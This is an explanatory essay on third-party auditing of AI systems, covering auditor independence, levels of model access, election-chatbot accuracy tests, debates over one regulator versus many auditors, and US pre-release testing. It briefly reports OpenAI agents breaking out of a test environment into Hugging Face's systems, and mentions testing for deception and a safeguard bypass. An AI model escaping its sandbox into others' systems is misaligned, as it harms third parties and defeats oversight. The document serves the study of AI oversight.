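# Third-party auditing of AI systems: who audits, what they may see, and what they may publish

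## What an AI audit is and what auditors can be shown

In a third-party AI audit, an organisation independent of the developer checks the developer, or one of its AI systems, against a claim or a standard. The idea comes from older trades. Accountants examine a firm's books and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books, and testing laboratories do much the same for consumer goods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the information that matters for safety at these companies is confidential, often with good reason, so they cannot publish all of it, and their own claims about their products are a poor substitute.

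### Who does the checking

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies to AI a convention from other industries, which classify audits by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a contract at stake. In the standard case, this is a customer or a firm the customer hires. For example, a city might buy a face recognition system and test it for bias. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the product, usually against a standard set in advance.

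A consultancy that the developer hires, on terms the developer writes, is hard to classify. Some people call its work a third-party audit, but Raji and colleagues doubt that it counts as external oversight, and they group hired consultants with in-house teams when discussing conflicts of interest. Their example is the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, in which HireVue was the intermediary between the auditors and the public. A firm in that position is closer to a second party than a third.

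People also use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" loosely. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit uses evaluations as evidence, along with documents, logs and interviews, to reach a judgement. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test, which produces observations under particular conditions, from an audit, which must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the question and state the limits of that judgement. Red-teaming is narrower than either. Testers act as attackers and try to make a system's safeguards fail. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but if the testers fail, a better attacker may still succeed. Neither result shows how often ordinary users encounter problems.

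### One audit, from claim to report

The claim that a chatbot gives correct voting information is too vague to audit as it stands. Companies make statements of this sort. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lists reliable information about voting and results among the company's aims. The auditor first has to settle which chatbot and version the claim covers, which questions, places and languages, and on what date. The auditor also needs a definition of "correct" and an acceptance criterion, meaning the error rate at which the claim fails.

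The auditor next gathers evidence. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, questioned six companies' models in June 2026 about voting in ten US states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask, with advice from current and former election officials, and five loaded questions containing a false or misleading claim. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before grading, they used official sources to write a full correct answer to each ordinary question. The possible grades were accurate and complete, incomplete or unclear, outdated, and plainly wrong. "Incomplete" was a serious grade because a voter who followed such an answer could still miss a deadline or lose a ballot. A language model made a first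 pass through the answers to ordinary questions, seven analysts assigned the grades, and the team rechecked a sample of 300.

Across all six models, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were good, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. Some 16% of the English answers were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

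The institute's researchers set no pass mark, so their work is strictly an evaluation, and a reader who wants to judge whether the claim holds has to choose a criterion. If 90% of answers must be accurate and complete, all six models fail. At 80%, GPT-5.5 passes in both languages and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passes only in English. If an auditor ignores omissions and counts only outdated or false statements, the overall English failure rate falls from 29% to 12%. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate test in October, in which 13.9% of answers on voting logistics from seven AI services were outdated or inaccurate. The two tests used different questions and products, so the agreement is only rough.

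The last step is to report the limits of the judgement. In the June test, the researchers reached five of the six models through the interface for programmers, which may lack instructions and safeguards that the consumer app has. They asked each question once, although a model's answers to the same question can vary. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely. The figures therefore describe how those models, accessed this way, handled hard questions in mid-June, and a voter using the app may get better or worse answers. Brundage and colleagues propose adding one of four "assurance levels" to show how much the auditors relied on the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

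Anthropic ran a first-party check on the same subject. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how often its Claude models triggered a web search when given more than 600 prompts about the US midterms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were consistently reaching up-to-date information. The June test, with search switched on, found that the same model answered 64% of ordinary English questions accurately and completely, and that it cited 2024 dates nine times. The two tests used different questions, but their results are compatible because Anthropic measured how often the model searched, and a model can search and still answer badly.

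### Four kinds of access

The institute did all of this from the outside. How much more an auditor could learn depends on what the developer is willing to show. The usual terms for this access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model and read its outputs. An audit that relies on this access alone is an output audit. It works well for counting errors but much less well for finding their causes. In the June test, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatched ballot signature. They said five business days after the election, but the 2026 rule is five calendar days. The researchers suspect the models erred because current information is hard to find online. That is plausible, but the fault could also lie in the training data or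 the search tool, and an auditor with only black-box access can't examine these separately.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, commonly the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Muse Spark, for example, twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. An auditor who sees only text would have to repeat the question many times to estimate how likely the same error was in the other answers, while an auditor who sees the probabilities can read this directly. A model that gives the right date a probability of 55% can print the same sentence as one that gives it 99.9%, but it is much less reliable for voters.

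White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its internal activity as it works on a question, and the means to retrain it. The auditor can then compute which changes of wording make an answer more likely to be wrong, where a black-box tester mostly has to guess. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies, but this covers only the replies requested. An auditor with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two users. If it doesn't differ at all, the evidence against pandering is much stronger. Retraining lets the auditor look for abilities that safety training only hid, such as writing fake notices that send voters to the wrong polling place,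 because a little further training can bring them back.

Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about the model, such as training data, documents, internal test results, deployment records, and conversations with staff. For the voting claim, an auditor could read the instructions that the consumer app adds to learn how far results from the programmers' interface apply to the app. Internal test reports would show whether the company had ever measured correctness or only searches. Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box access. An auditor with every document but no login cannot ask the chatbot questions, so a thorough audit needs some access to the model as well as information about it.

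The meanings of these labels vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, system prompts and the databases a model searches, but no access to the model's internals. Most of that material counts as outside-the-box in the older scheme. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" unless the report also lists what the auditors saw.

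Outside researchers mostly get black-box access, while in-house teams can see everything inside the model, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). In-house teams still have an incomplete picture, because outsiders come across behaviour in real use that controlled tests do not bring out. The exact terms of access are hard to establish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) offers a scale of access levels but had to build it from public information, which may not match what companies really allow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the value of more access depends on the task.

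### What developers use outsiders for

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, described three functions outside assessors can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of each.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests. The assessor may rerun them, ask whether they measure the right thing, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff retrained the model to be dangerous so they could estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results to review, and changed the procedure after their comments.

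Robustness means testing the same safety conclusions with the assessor's own methods, including attacks. Outside groups examined early versions of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and for signs of deception. Supplementation means adding expertise that the developer lacks. For example, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse any request, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice.

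To confirm the voting claim, an auditor would rerun Anthropic's prompts and ask whether a triggered search is the right thing to count. The June test is robustness work. Election officials who helped a company write its test questions would be supplementing the company's testing, which is hardly an audit. The Forum itself describes supplementation as less about judging safety claims than about designing tests for the developer.

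All three functions start from the developer's needs. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to be most informative, and assessors receive the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria, adjust the scope as problems appear, and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Both sides accept outside scrutiny in principle but disagree about who should direct it.

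### From web platforms to frontier models

Outsiders were auditing algorithms long before chatbots, mostly uninvited. Academics and journalists found bias in online advertising, hiring tools, tenant screening and criminal justice software, and Raji and colleagues credit this work with lawsuits, moratoriums and redesigned products. The best-known case is Gender Shades, an audit of face recognition by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. The US standards agency NIST had been testing such systems regularly, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, so it had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Journalists later audited chatbots in the same way. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate, including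 one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians can vote by text message. A follow-up, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, was an output audit in the full sense because it treated the companies' published election policies as claims and checked four chatbots against them.

Testing before release began with frontier models, and OpenAI has given outside groups early versions since GPT-4 in 2023. At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues still found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and the voluntary audits they knew of at leading developers relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Government institutes in Britain and the United States then began testing models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. By GPT-5, in 2025, some assessors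 could also use versions without safeguards or read the model's written reasoning. In 2026 auditors began working inside the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the inquiry covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. That autumn Anthropic and OpenAI both announced longer stays for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

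## One regulator or many auditors

The three researchers who went to OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach were the only outsiders to investigate it, according to Goyal and colleagues, so there was no second team to find anything they missed. A government agency with the legal power to demand records might have learned more than researchers who agreed on a list of questions with the company. Several independent teams might also have learned more, because each would have followed its own suspicions. Advocates of stronger auditing disagree about which approach is better, and the answer depends partly on how often different auditors miss the same things.

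### The case for many auditors

No single group has the time or knowledge to test everything a general-purpose model does. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election test covered only English and Spanish. The Spanish answers were worse, so answers in Vietnamese or Navajo may also be worse, but another group would have to test them. Raji and colleagues argue more broadly that a company's own auditors tend to look for problems that worry regulators or paying customers. A firm that sells policing software listens to police departments, but people in the neighbourhoods they patrol may have different complaints. Raji and colleagues therefore want public interest groups, law firms and journalists to count as auditors alongside academics, who tend to choose questions that are new enough to publish.

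The record of outside auditors supports this. Repeated outside audits showed that discrimination in Facebook's job and housing advertisements continued after the company said it would stop it. The Gender Shades audit of face recognition shaped an engineering standard for such software. Public agencies have a patchier record in the same survey. Besides NIST's gap on face recognition, the US Food and Drug Administration largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI. If one agency runs the only test, anything the test leaves out goes unmeasured, no matter how often the agency repeats it.

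Auditors also differ in what they think to try. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for failures in generative AI, once unaided and once with an AI assistant. Unaided, only two of them tried to extract private information. Five people picked at random would have had about a 14% chance of including someone who tried it, and it would have taken 21 to make the chance better than even. Each person made only three or four attempts, so a professional with a month would cover much more. Still, the figures suggest that extra auditors widen coverage slowly unless somebody gives them different jobs. With the AI assistant, more people tried the rarer strategies, but the average number of failure types each person covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which could be chance.

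There is also a political argument for having many auditors. A government can cut an agency's budget or tell its staff to stop publishing, and the companies an agency oversees can gradually win its staff over, which is known as regulatory capture. A dozen organisations with separate funding are harder to control in these ways, particularly if some are abroad. The public can also compare their results. Someone who distrusts the group behind the June election test, for instance, can check its error rate against that of the October test.

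Having many auditors offers less protection when they all depend on the same company for access. If a developer restricts them all in the same way, they share the same blind spot, and adding more auditors hardly helps.

### The case for one regulator

One argument for a single regulator is that it can compel companies to disclose information. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit schemes in fields such as finance, food and medical devices, and in every one the auditor had some way of seeing confidential information. Outside auditors of AI usually have to ask for such information or do without it. A statute could give an agency the right to copy records and question staff, with penalties for refusal. It could also give approved private auditors the same rights, so the need for access is a better argument for legislation than for having only one auditor.

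Some tests are hard to divide among many auditors because they draw on knowledge that governments will not give to a non-profit, such as which software flaws an intelligence agency considers most dangerous. The people who write and run those tests need security clearances. Publishing the questions would help attackers and let developers train their models for the test.

A single regulator can also apply one standard. Without a common standard, a company can advertise whichever result it likes. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had collected people's photographs. But inspectors can still interpret the same standard differently. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite,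 food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent, and an agency can provide both.

If several parties share an audit and all miss a fault, it would be hard to say which of them should have caught it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on audits of systems built from several AI components. More than ten distinct roles appeared in these audits, and more than two-thirds of the audits split joint responsibilities among several parties, most of them neither external nor independent. About two-thirds of the audits were only proposals, so the finding reflects how researchers design audits more than how people carry them out. Even so, a legislature that wants to know why a dangerous model reached the public would find it easier to question one agency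 than a dozen contractors.

A public regulator would be hard to staff. Raji and colleagues doubt that a fully public inspection system is possible soon, because inspecting AI requires more people, expertise and speed than government agencies have. A 2022 bill in Congress would have added 75 posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to deal with automated decisions across the economy.

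### How much more do five auditors find?

The case for many auditors rests largely on the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each private auditor has a 30% chance of finding a given fault, independently of the others. Each then has a 70% chance of missing it, and the chance that five all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A single regulator would need an 83% chance of finding the fault to do as well, nearly three times that of each private auditor.

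The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that auditors miss faults independently. Suppose instead that all auditors miss the same one fault in five, perhaps because they use the same test questions or because none of them can see the training data. If each auditor finds each remaining fault with probability 0.375, its overall success rate is still 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, so nobody could detect the shared blind spot from one auditor's success rate. Yet five auditors now miss a fault with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625⁵, or about 0.28, and adding more auditors can't bring that below 0.20.

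More auditors also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a system that has none, five auditors will produce at least one such report 23% of the time.

| Number of auditors | Faults all miss, if independent | Faults all miss, if one in five is a shared blind spot | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 51% | 10% |
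| 3 | 34% | 40% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 28% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% | 40% |

A second auditor is nearly as useful when the two auditors share a blind spot as when they don't. The difference grows with later auditors, and by the tenth, the extra work mostly produces false alarms.

One response to false alarms is to act only when at least two of the five auditors report the same fault. This cuts the false alarm rate from 23% to about 2%, but the panel then misses about half of all real faults because it ignores those that only one auditor noticed. Investigating each report on its merits is better. The investigator needs access and authority, which is a reason to have a regulator even if private auditors do most of the searching.

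Covering the blind spot requires a different kind of auditor. If a sixth auditor joins the five above, works in another way, and has a 0.3 chance of finding any fault, including those in the others' blind spot, the six together miss about 19% of faults. With a sixth auditor of the same kind as the first five, they would miss 25%. Even an unlimited number of similar auditors could not bring the figure below 20%.

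The numbers in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured how often organisations that audit AI miss the same problems. Older evidence from software suggests that the overlap is unlikely to be zero. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and people working separately make the same mistakes on them.

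### When extra auditors stop helping

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), a paper about AI agents that audit other AI agents, builds partly on Knight and Leveson's experiment. Its formula has the same form as the one above. Every auditor that uses the same components as the audited system misses a share γ of faults, and each auditor independently misses any other fault with probability q. With k such auditors, a fault escapes all of them with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, which approaches γ as k grows.

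Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a reviewer misses 10% of faults overall. Under that assumption, as auditors are added, the share of faults that escapes detection levels off at 9.0% if the auditors run on the same model family as the audited agent, 4.6% if they run on models from different vendors, and 0.5% if they also include a fixed, rule-based checker. In each case, adding more than three or four auditors helps little.

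Three or four auditors may not be enough for a frontier developer, because that number depends on the assumption that each reviewer misses only 10% of faults. Three such reviewers would together find nearly every fault that any of them could find, so a fourth would add little. In the earlier example, where each auditor misses 70% of faults, ten auditors are needed to get within one percentage point of the floor.

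The heights of the floors are also uncertain, because they are calculated from chosen inputs. The paper's random simulation only checks the computer code, and Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their figures are not evidence about any real agent. The 4.6% comes from a study of nine language models that judged other models' text. The judges came from seven model families, but their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The overlap may be larger or smaller in auditing, which is a different task from judging text.

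Even if the overlap is the same, 4.6% is the largest floor that the data allow. Perhaps every fault can be found and some are just harder to find than others. That assumption fits the same data, but under it the share of faults missed by every reviewer falls to 3.2% with three reviewers and 0.94% with nine, and it keeps falling as more are added. Researchers can't tell which account is right by comparing the judges two at a time. They would have to measure how often three or more reviewers miss the same fault.

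The model also leaves out false alarms, so adding an auditor never does harm in it. It includes human auditors only as people who may or may not report what a machine found. A government therefore can't use the model to decide how many human audit organisations it needs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander examine what makes an auditor independent. They compare an outside firm whose auditing agent belongs to the same model family as the audited agent with an in-house team that uses different models. Both have records that nobody can secretly alter. Among faults that the audited agent missed, the outside firm finds and reports 8.9% of the types it handles worst, compared with 51.6% for the in-house team. They also consider an auditor appointed by a regulator that uses different models but has to rely on logs the system's operator could rewrite, and it never catches an operator who does so. The percentages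 depend heavily on the inputs, and the in-house figure drops to 30.6% under a less generous reading of one of them. Still, it seems right that a regulator with no financial ties to a company can share its blind spots if it uses the company's tools and relies on the company's records.

### Pre-release testing in the United States

In 2026 the US government set up a concentrated form of review for frontier models through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up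 to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order states that its section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The Federation of American Scientists, another policy organisation, points out that a company faces no legally enforceable penalty for departing from the voluntary review. Both can be right, because the government's power over Anthropic came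 from export law, and a company deciding whether to volunteer for review would have known that the government had used it.

Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know the framework's legal basis, since Congress had passed no law to create it.

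The lawsuit produced only an index. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director reported that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the office withheld the records despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

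There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, but not the whole programme. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that classifying the benchmark might be justified but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

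Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the government's June decision on Anthropic's model as arbitrary. It says a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it acted for safety or to punish a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. A public threshold and test result would at least have let people check whether the decision followed from them. Publishing both would also help an honest regulator, because 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to a Pew Research Center survey that the Federation of American Scientists cites.

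The arrangement also lacks some advantages people expect from a single regulator. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but the Treasury, the NSA and a cybersecurity agency share the design of the framework and are to consult several other offices. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could pass it and still give voters the wrong deadline or treat job applicants unfairly, and the order does not provide for testing for these problems.

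Government testers can publish their results. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models and publishes reports on its findings. Other researchers can dispute its methods or try to repeat its tests, which gives the institute some of the criticism that several auditors would give one another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's established model-testing body, used to publish findings too. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), posted on Senator Ted Budd's website in June, a senator cites reports that CAISI was ordered to stop publishing. If the reports are right, a single instruction ended the publication of US government test results. The British institute's openness is also a policy that a minister could reverse.

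### Mixed designs

Other industries rarely rely on purely public or purely private auditing. Private auditors carry out the audits in six of the ten third-party schemes in Raji and colleagues' survey, and public agencies do so in the other four. In all six private schemes, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must first be accredited by a recognised body.

Raji and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, with many kinds of auditor under one oversight board. The uninvited outsiders they praise had no dependable access and no agreed standard of good work, and companies could ignore or misuse their results. The proposed board would decide who qualifies as an auditor, set the scope of audits and discipline auditors who break the rules. A national system for reporting AI incidents would help direct auditors to likely problems. But people in poor and minority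 neighbourhoods often complain less about the same conditions, so auditors who simply followed the complaints would neglect those neighbourhoods.

The model for the board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that also paid its auditor consulting fees. One study found that the board's inspections raised the quality of audits because weaker auditors left the market. Another found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. These findings are encouraging, but financial auditors had detailed accounting rules long before the board existed. AI auditors have nothing comparable, so an AI board would have to develop standards while enforcing them.

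A board would also have to be careful about what it standardised. Suppose a compulsory test method raised each auditor's chance of finding a fault from 30% to 40%, but also raised the share of faults that no auditor could find from 20% to 30%. Five auditors together would then miss 31% of faults instead of 28%, even though each had improved. Raji and colleagues similarly warn that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes. A board could avoid much of the problem by standardising what auditors report, such as the version they tested and the access they had, and letting them choose their methods. It could also assign different tasks to different auditors, which the study of 71 people suggests would widen coverage faster than adding more auditors.

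Several proposals for US government testing would limit its secrecy. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework in law, and to explain its current policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's job by statute and give CAISI the lead in evaluation. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overrule the decision. These changes would make the government more accountable, but they would not add a second tester. Licensed private auditors could provide one, though companies might then look for a lenient auditor.

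Another government could fill it too. An institute abroad with its own staff and methods is less likely to share the NSA's blind spots, and the White House can't tell it what to publish. But it needs early access to American models. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October survey of unknowns about the US framework, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute may be unable to test the most capable American models until after their release.

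## Testing outputs from the outside

Anyone with an account can test a model after release, including an institute that got no early access to it. Most outside audits work this way. The auditor defines a failure, chooses inputs, sends them to the system, grades the answers, and reports an estimated failure rate with a margin of error. Each step leaves room for judgement. In 2026 several groups questioned chatbots about elections and published failure rates ranging from zero to 90%.

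### Defining a failure

States United, a non-profit that works on elections, found no verifiable factual error in 402 answers it collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February (*AI and Elections*, 2026). Forum AI, an AI evaluation company, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though only about 36% contained a factual error.

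The two groups asked different questions, but their definitions of accuracy also explain much of the difference in their results. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, its list left out candidates 88.9% of the time. These answers still counted as accurate because everyone listed was a real candidate, though a voter choosing between candidates would probably call them failures. Auditors should decide how to count such answers before they see any, because afterwards they can pick whichever definition suits their argument.

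### Choosing the questions

To learn how often real users get bad answers, an auditor would ideally draw a random sample of the questions those users ask. The companies hold these questions and outsiders rarely see them, so auditors write their own, borrow them from search engines, or take them from public datasets.

Test questions are hard to match to what people really ask, partly because that changes quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, were about elections or voting during one week before mid-October. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about five on elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share had passed 5% by Election Day. People mostly wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were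 much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. A test with only questions about deadlines would miss those conversations.

Auditors can ask a larger share of hard questions than real users do if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose 90% of voters' questions are easy and get wrong answers 1% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and get wrong answers 20% of the time. The overall error rate is 2.9%. An auditor who spends half the queries on hard questions will find errors in 10.5% of answers. To recover the 2.9% figure, the auditor has to weight the easy and hard results by their shares of real use, and an outsider usually has to guess those shares.

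### Collecting the answers

The cheapest method is to have a program send questions through the interface that AI companies provide for software developers. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June test, de la Fuente and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that connects to many companies' models. Their program set each query's location to the right state, kept the provider's default setting for randomness, and logged whether the model had searched the web. Another team could repeat the procedure in a day or so, although grading the answers would take longer.

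A program of this kind has no personal history, while a real user may have months of it. To imitate such users, auditors can create accounts with chosen locations, interests or past activity, then compare what each account receives. Fake accounts may break a company's terms of use, which can expose researchers to bans or lawsuits. They are also slow to run. Meta offered no comparable developer interface, so de la Fuente and colleagues created new accounts, typed every question by hand and reset the chatbot's memory each time. They could not be sure that the reset cleared everything.

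States United tried to find out whether a user's history affects Google's answers by comparing a private browsing session with an account that had a record of reading election-sceptic material. Around February 2, partway through the study, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links. All 79 answers to the sceptic's account came after that change, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of browsing history from that of the date. Running both sessions at the same time would have avoided the problem. The question is still worth asking, because AI answers about elections can differ from one user to another. The political scientist Adam Berinsky and two colleagues are studying these answers, but they told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definite conclusions about bias or accuracy.

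Volunteers can test a system using accounts with real histories. Some run test questions on their own accounts, and others donate records of their ordinary use. In 2020 and 2021, about 37,000 people installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that let them report YouTube videos they regretted watching. They sent in about 3,400 reports. The reports described recommendations YouTube had made to real people, which no simulated account could supply, but they couldn't show how common bad recommendations were because people chose when to report. An extension that records everything solves that problem, but the people who agree to install it may still differ from other users, and their records can include private information.

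Auditors can also bring people together to look for faults. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models, trying to make them misbehave. Smaller events can use specialists, who are more likely to notice when a plausible answer is wrong. PBS published an account of one at Columbia University in early 2024, where election officials and AI researchers tested five models together. The testers rated the answers by majority vote, which produced the Proof News finding that about half were inaccurate.

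### How many answers are enough?

If an auditor asks n questions, the answers are independent, and the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 answers without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, while a claim of "under 1 in 10,000" needs 30,000 such answers. A program can collect that many quickly, but a person grading them at two minutes each would need 1,000 hours.

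For States United's 402 clean answers, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.75%. This is too low, because the 79 answers to the sceptic's account were lists of links with no text that could be wrong. Excluding them raises the limit to 0.93%, and excluding the many link-only answers from the private session would raise it further.

The answers were not independent either, because the researchers asked the services the same set of questions about three states over several weeks. If an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each, and the system always answers the same question the same way, the 300 answers provide only as much evidence as 30. The upper limit is then about 10% instead of 1%. Repeating a question shows how much its answer varies, but the auditor needs new questions to learn how the system answers other questions.

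Differences between groups take more data to establish. Imagine that an auditor sends a lending model 500 applications from each of two groups, and it approves 60% of one and 55% of the other. The variance of each approval rate is p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) ≈ 0.06.

The result is a gap of 5 ± 6 points, which is compatible with no gap. With 2,000 applications from each group, it becomes 5 ± 3, and the auditor can conclude that a gap exists. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries.

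The same formula also helps in reading league tables. In the June test, each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came second, with 84%. Assuming the answers are independent, the gap is about 5 ± 8 percentage points. De la Fuente and colleagues rightly describe differences between models as indicative. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, at 61%, is far too large to be due to chance, although the researchers collected Muse Spark's answers differently.

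### Getting more from each query

An auditor can save money by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But with ordinary statistics, an auditor who checks the results after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first gap significant at the 5% level will accuse a fair system about 19% of the time.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a method that lets an auditor stop testing early. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each pair of queries, one from each group, the auditor bets part of the money on which group the system will favour. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. If it reaches $20, the auditor can stop and report a gap between the groups. The auditor may look at the results after every pair because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence.

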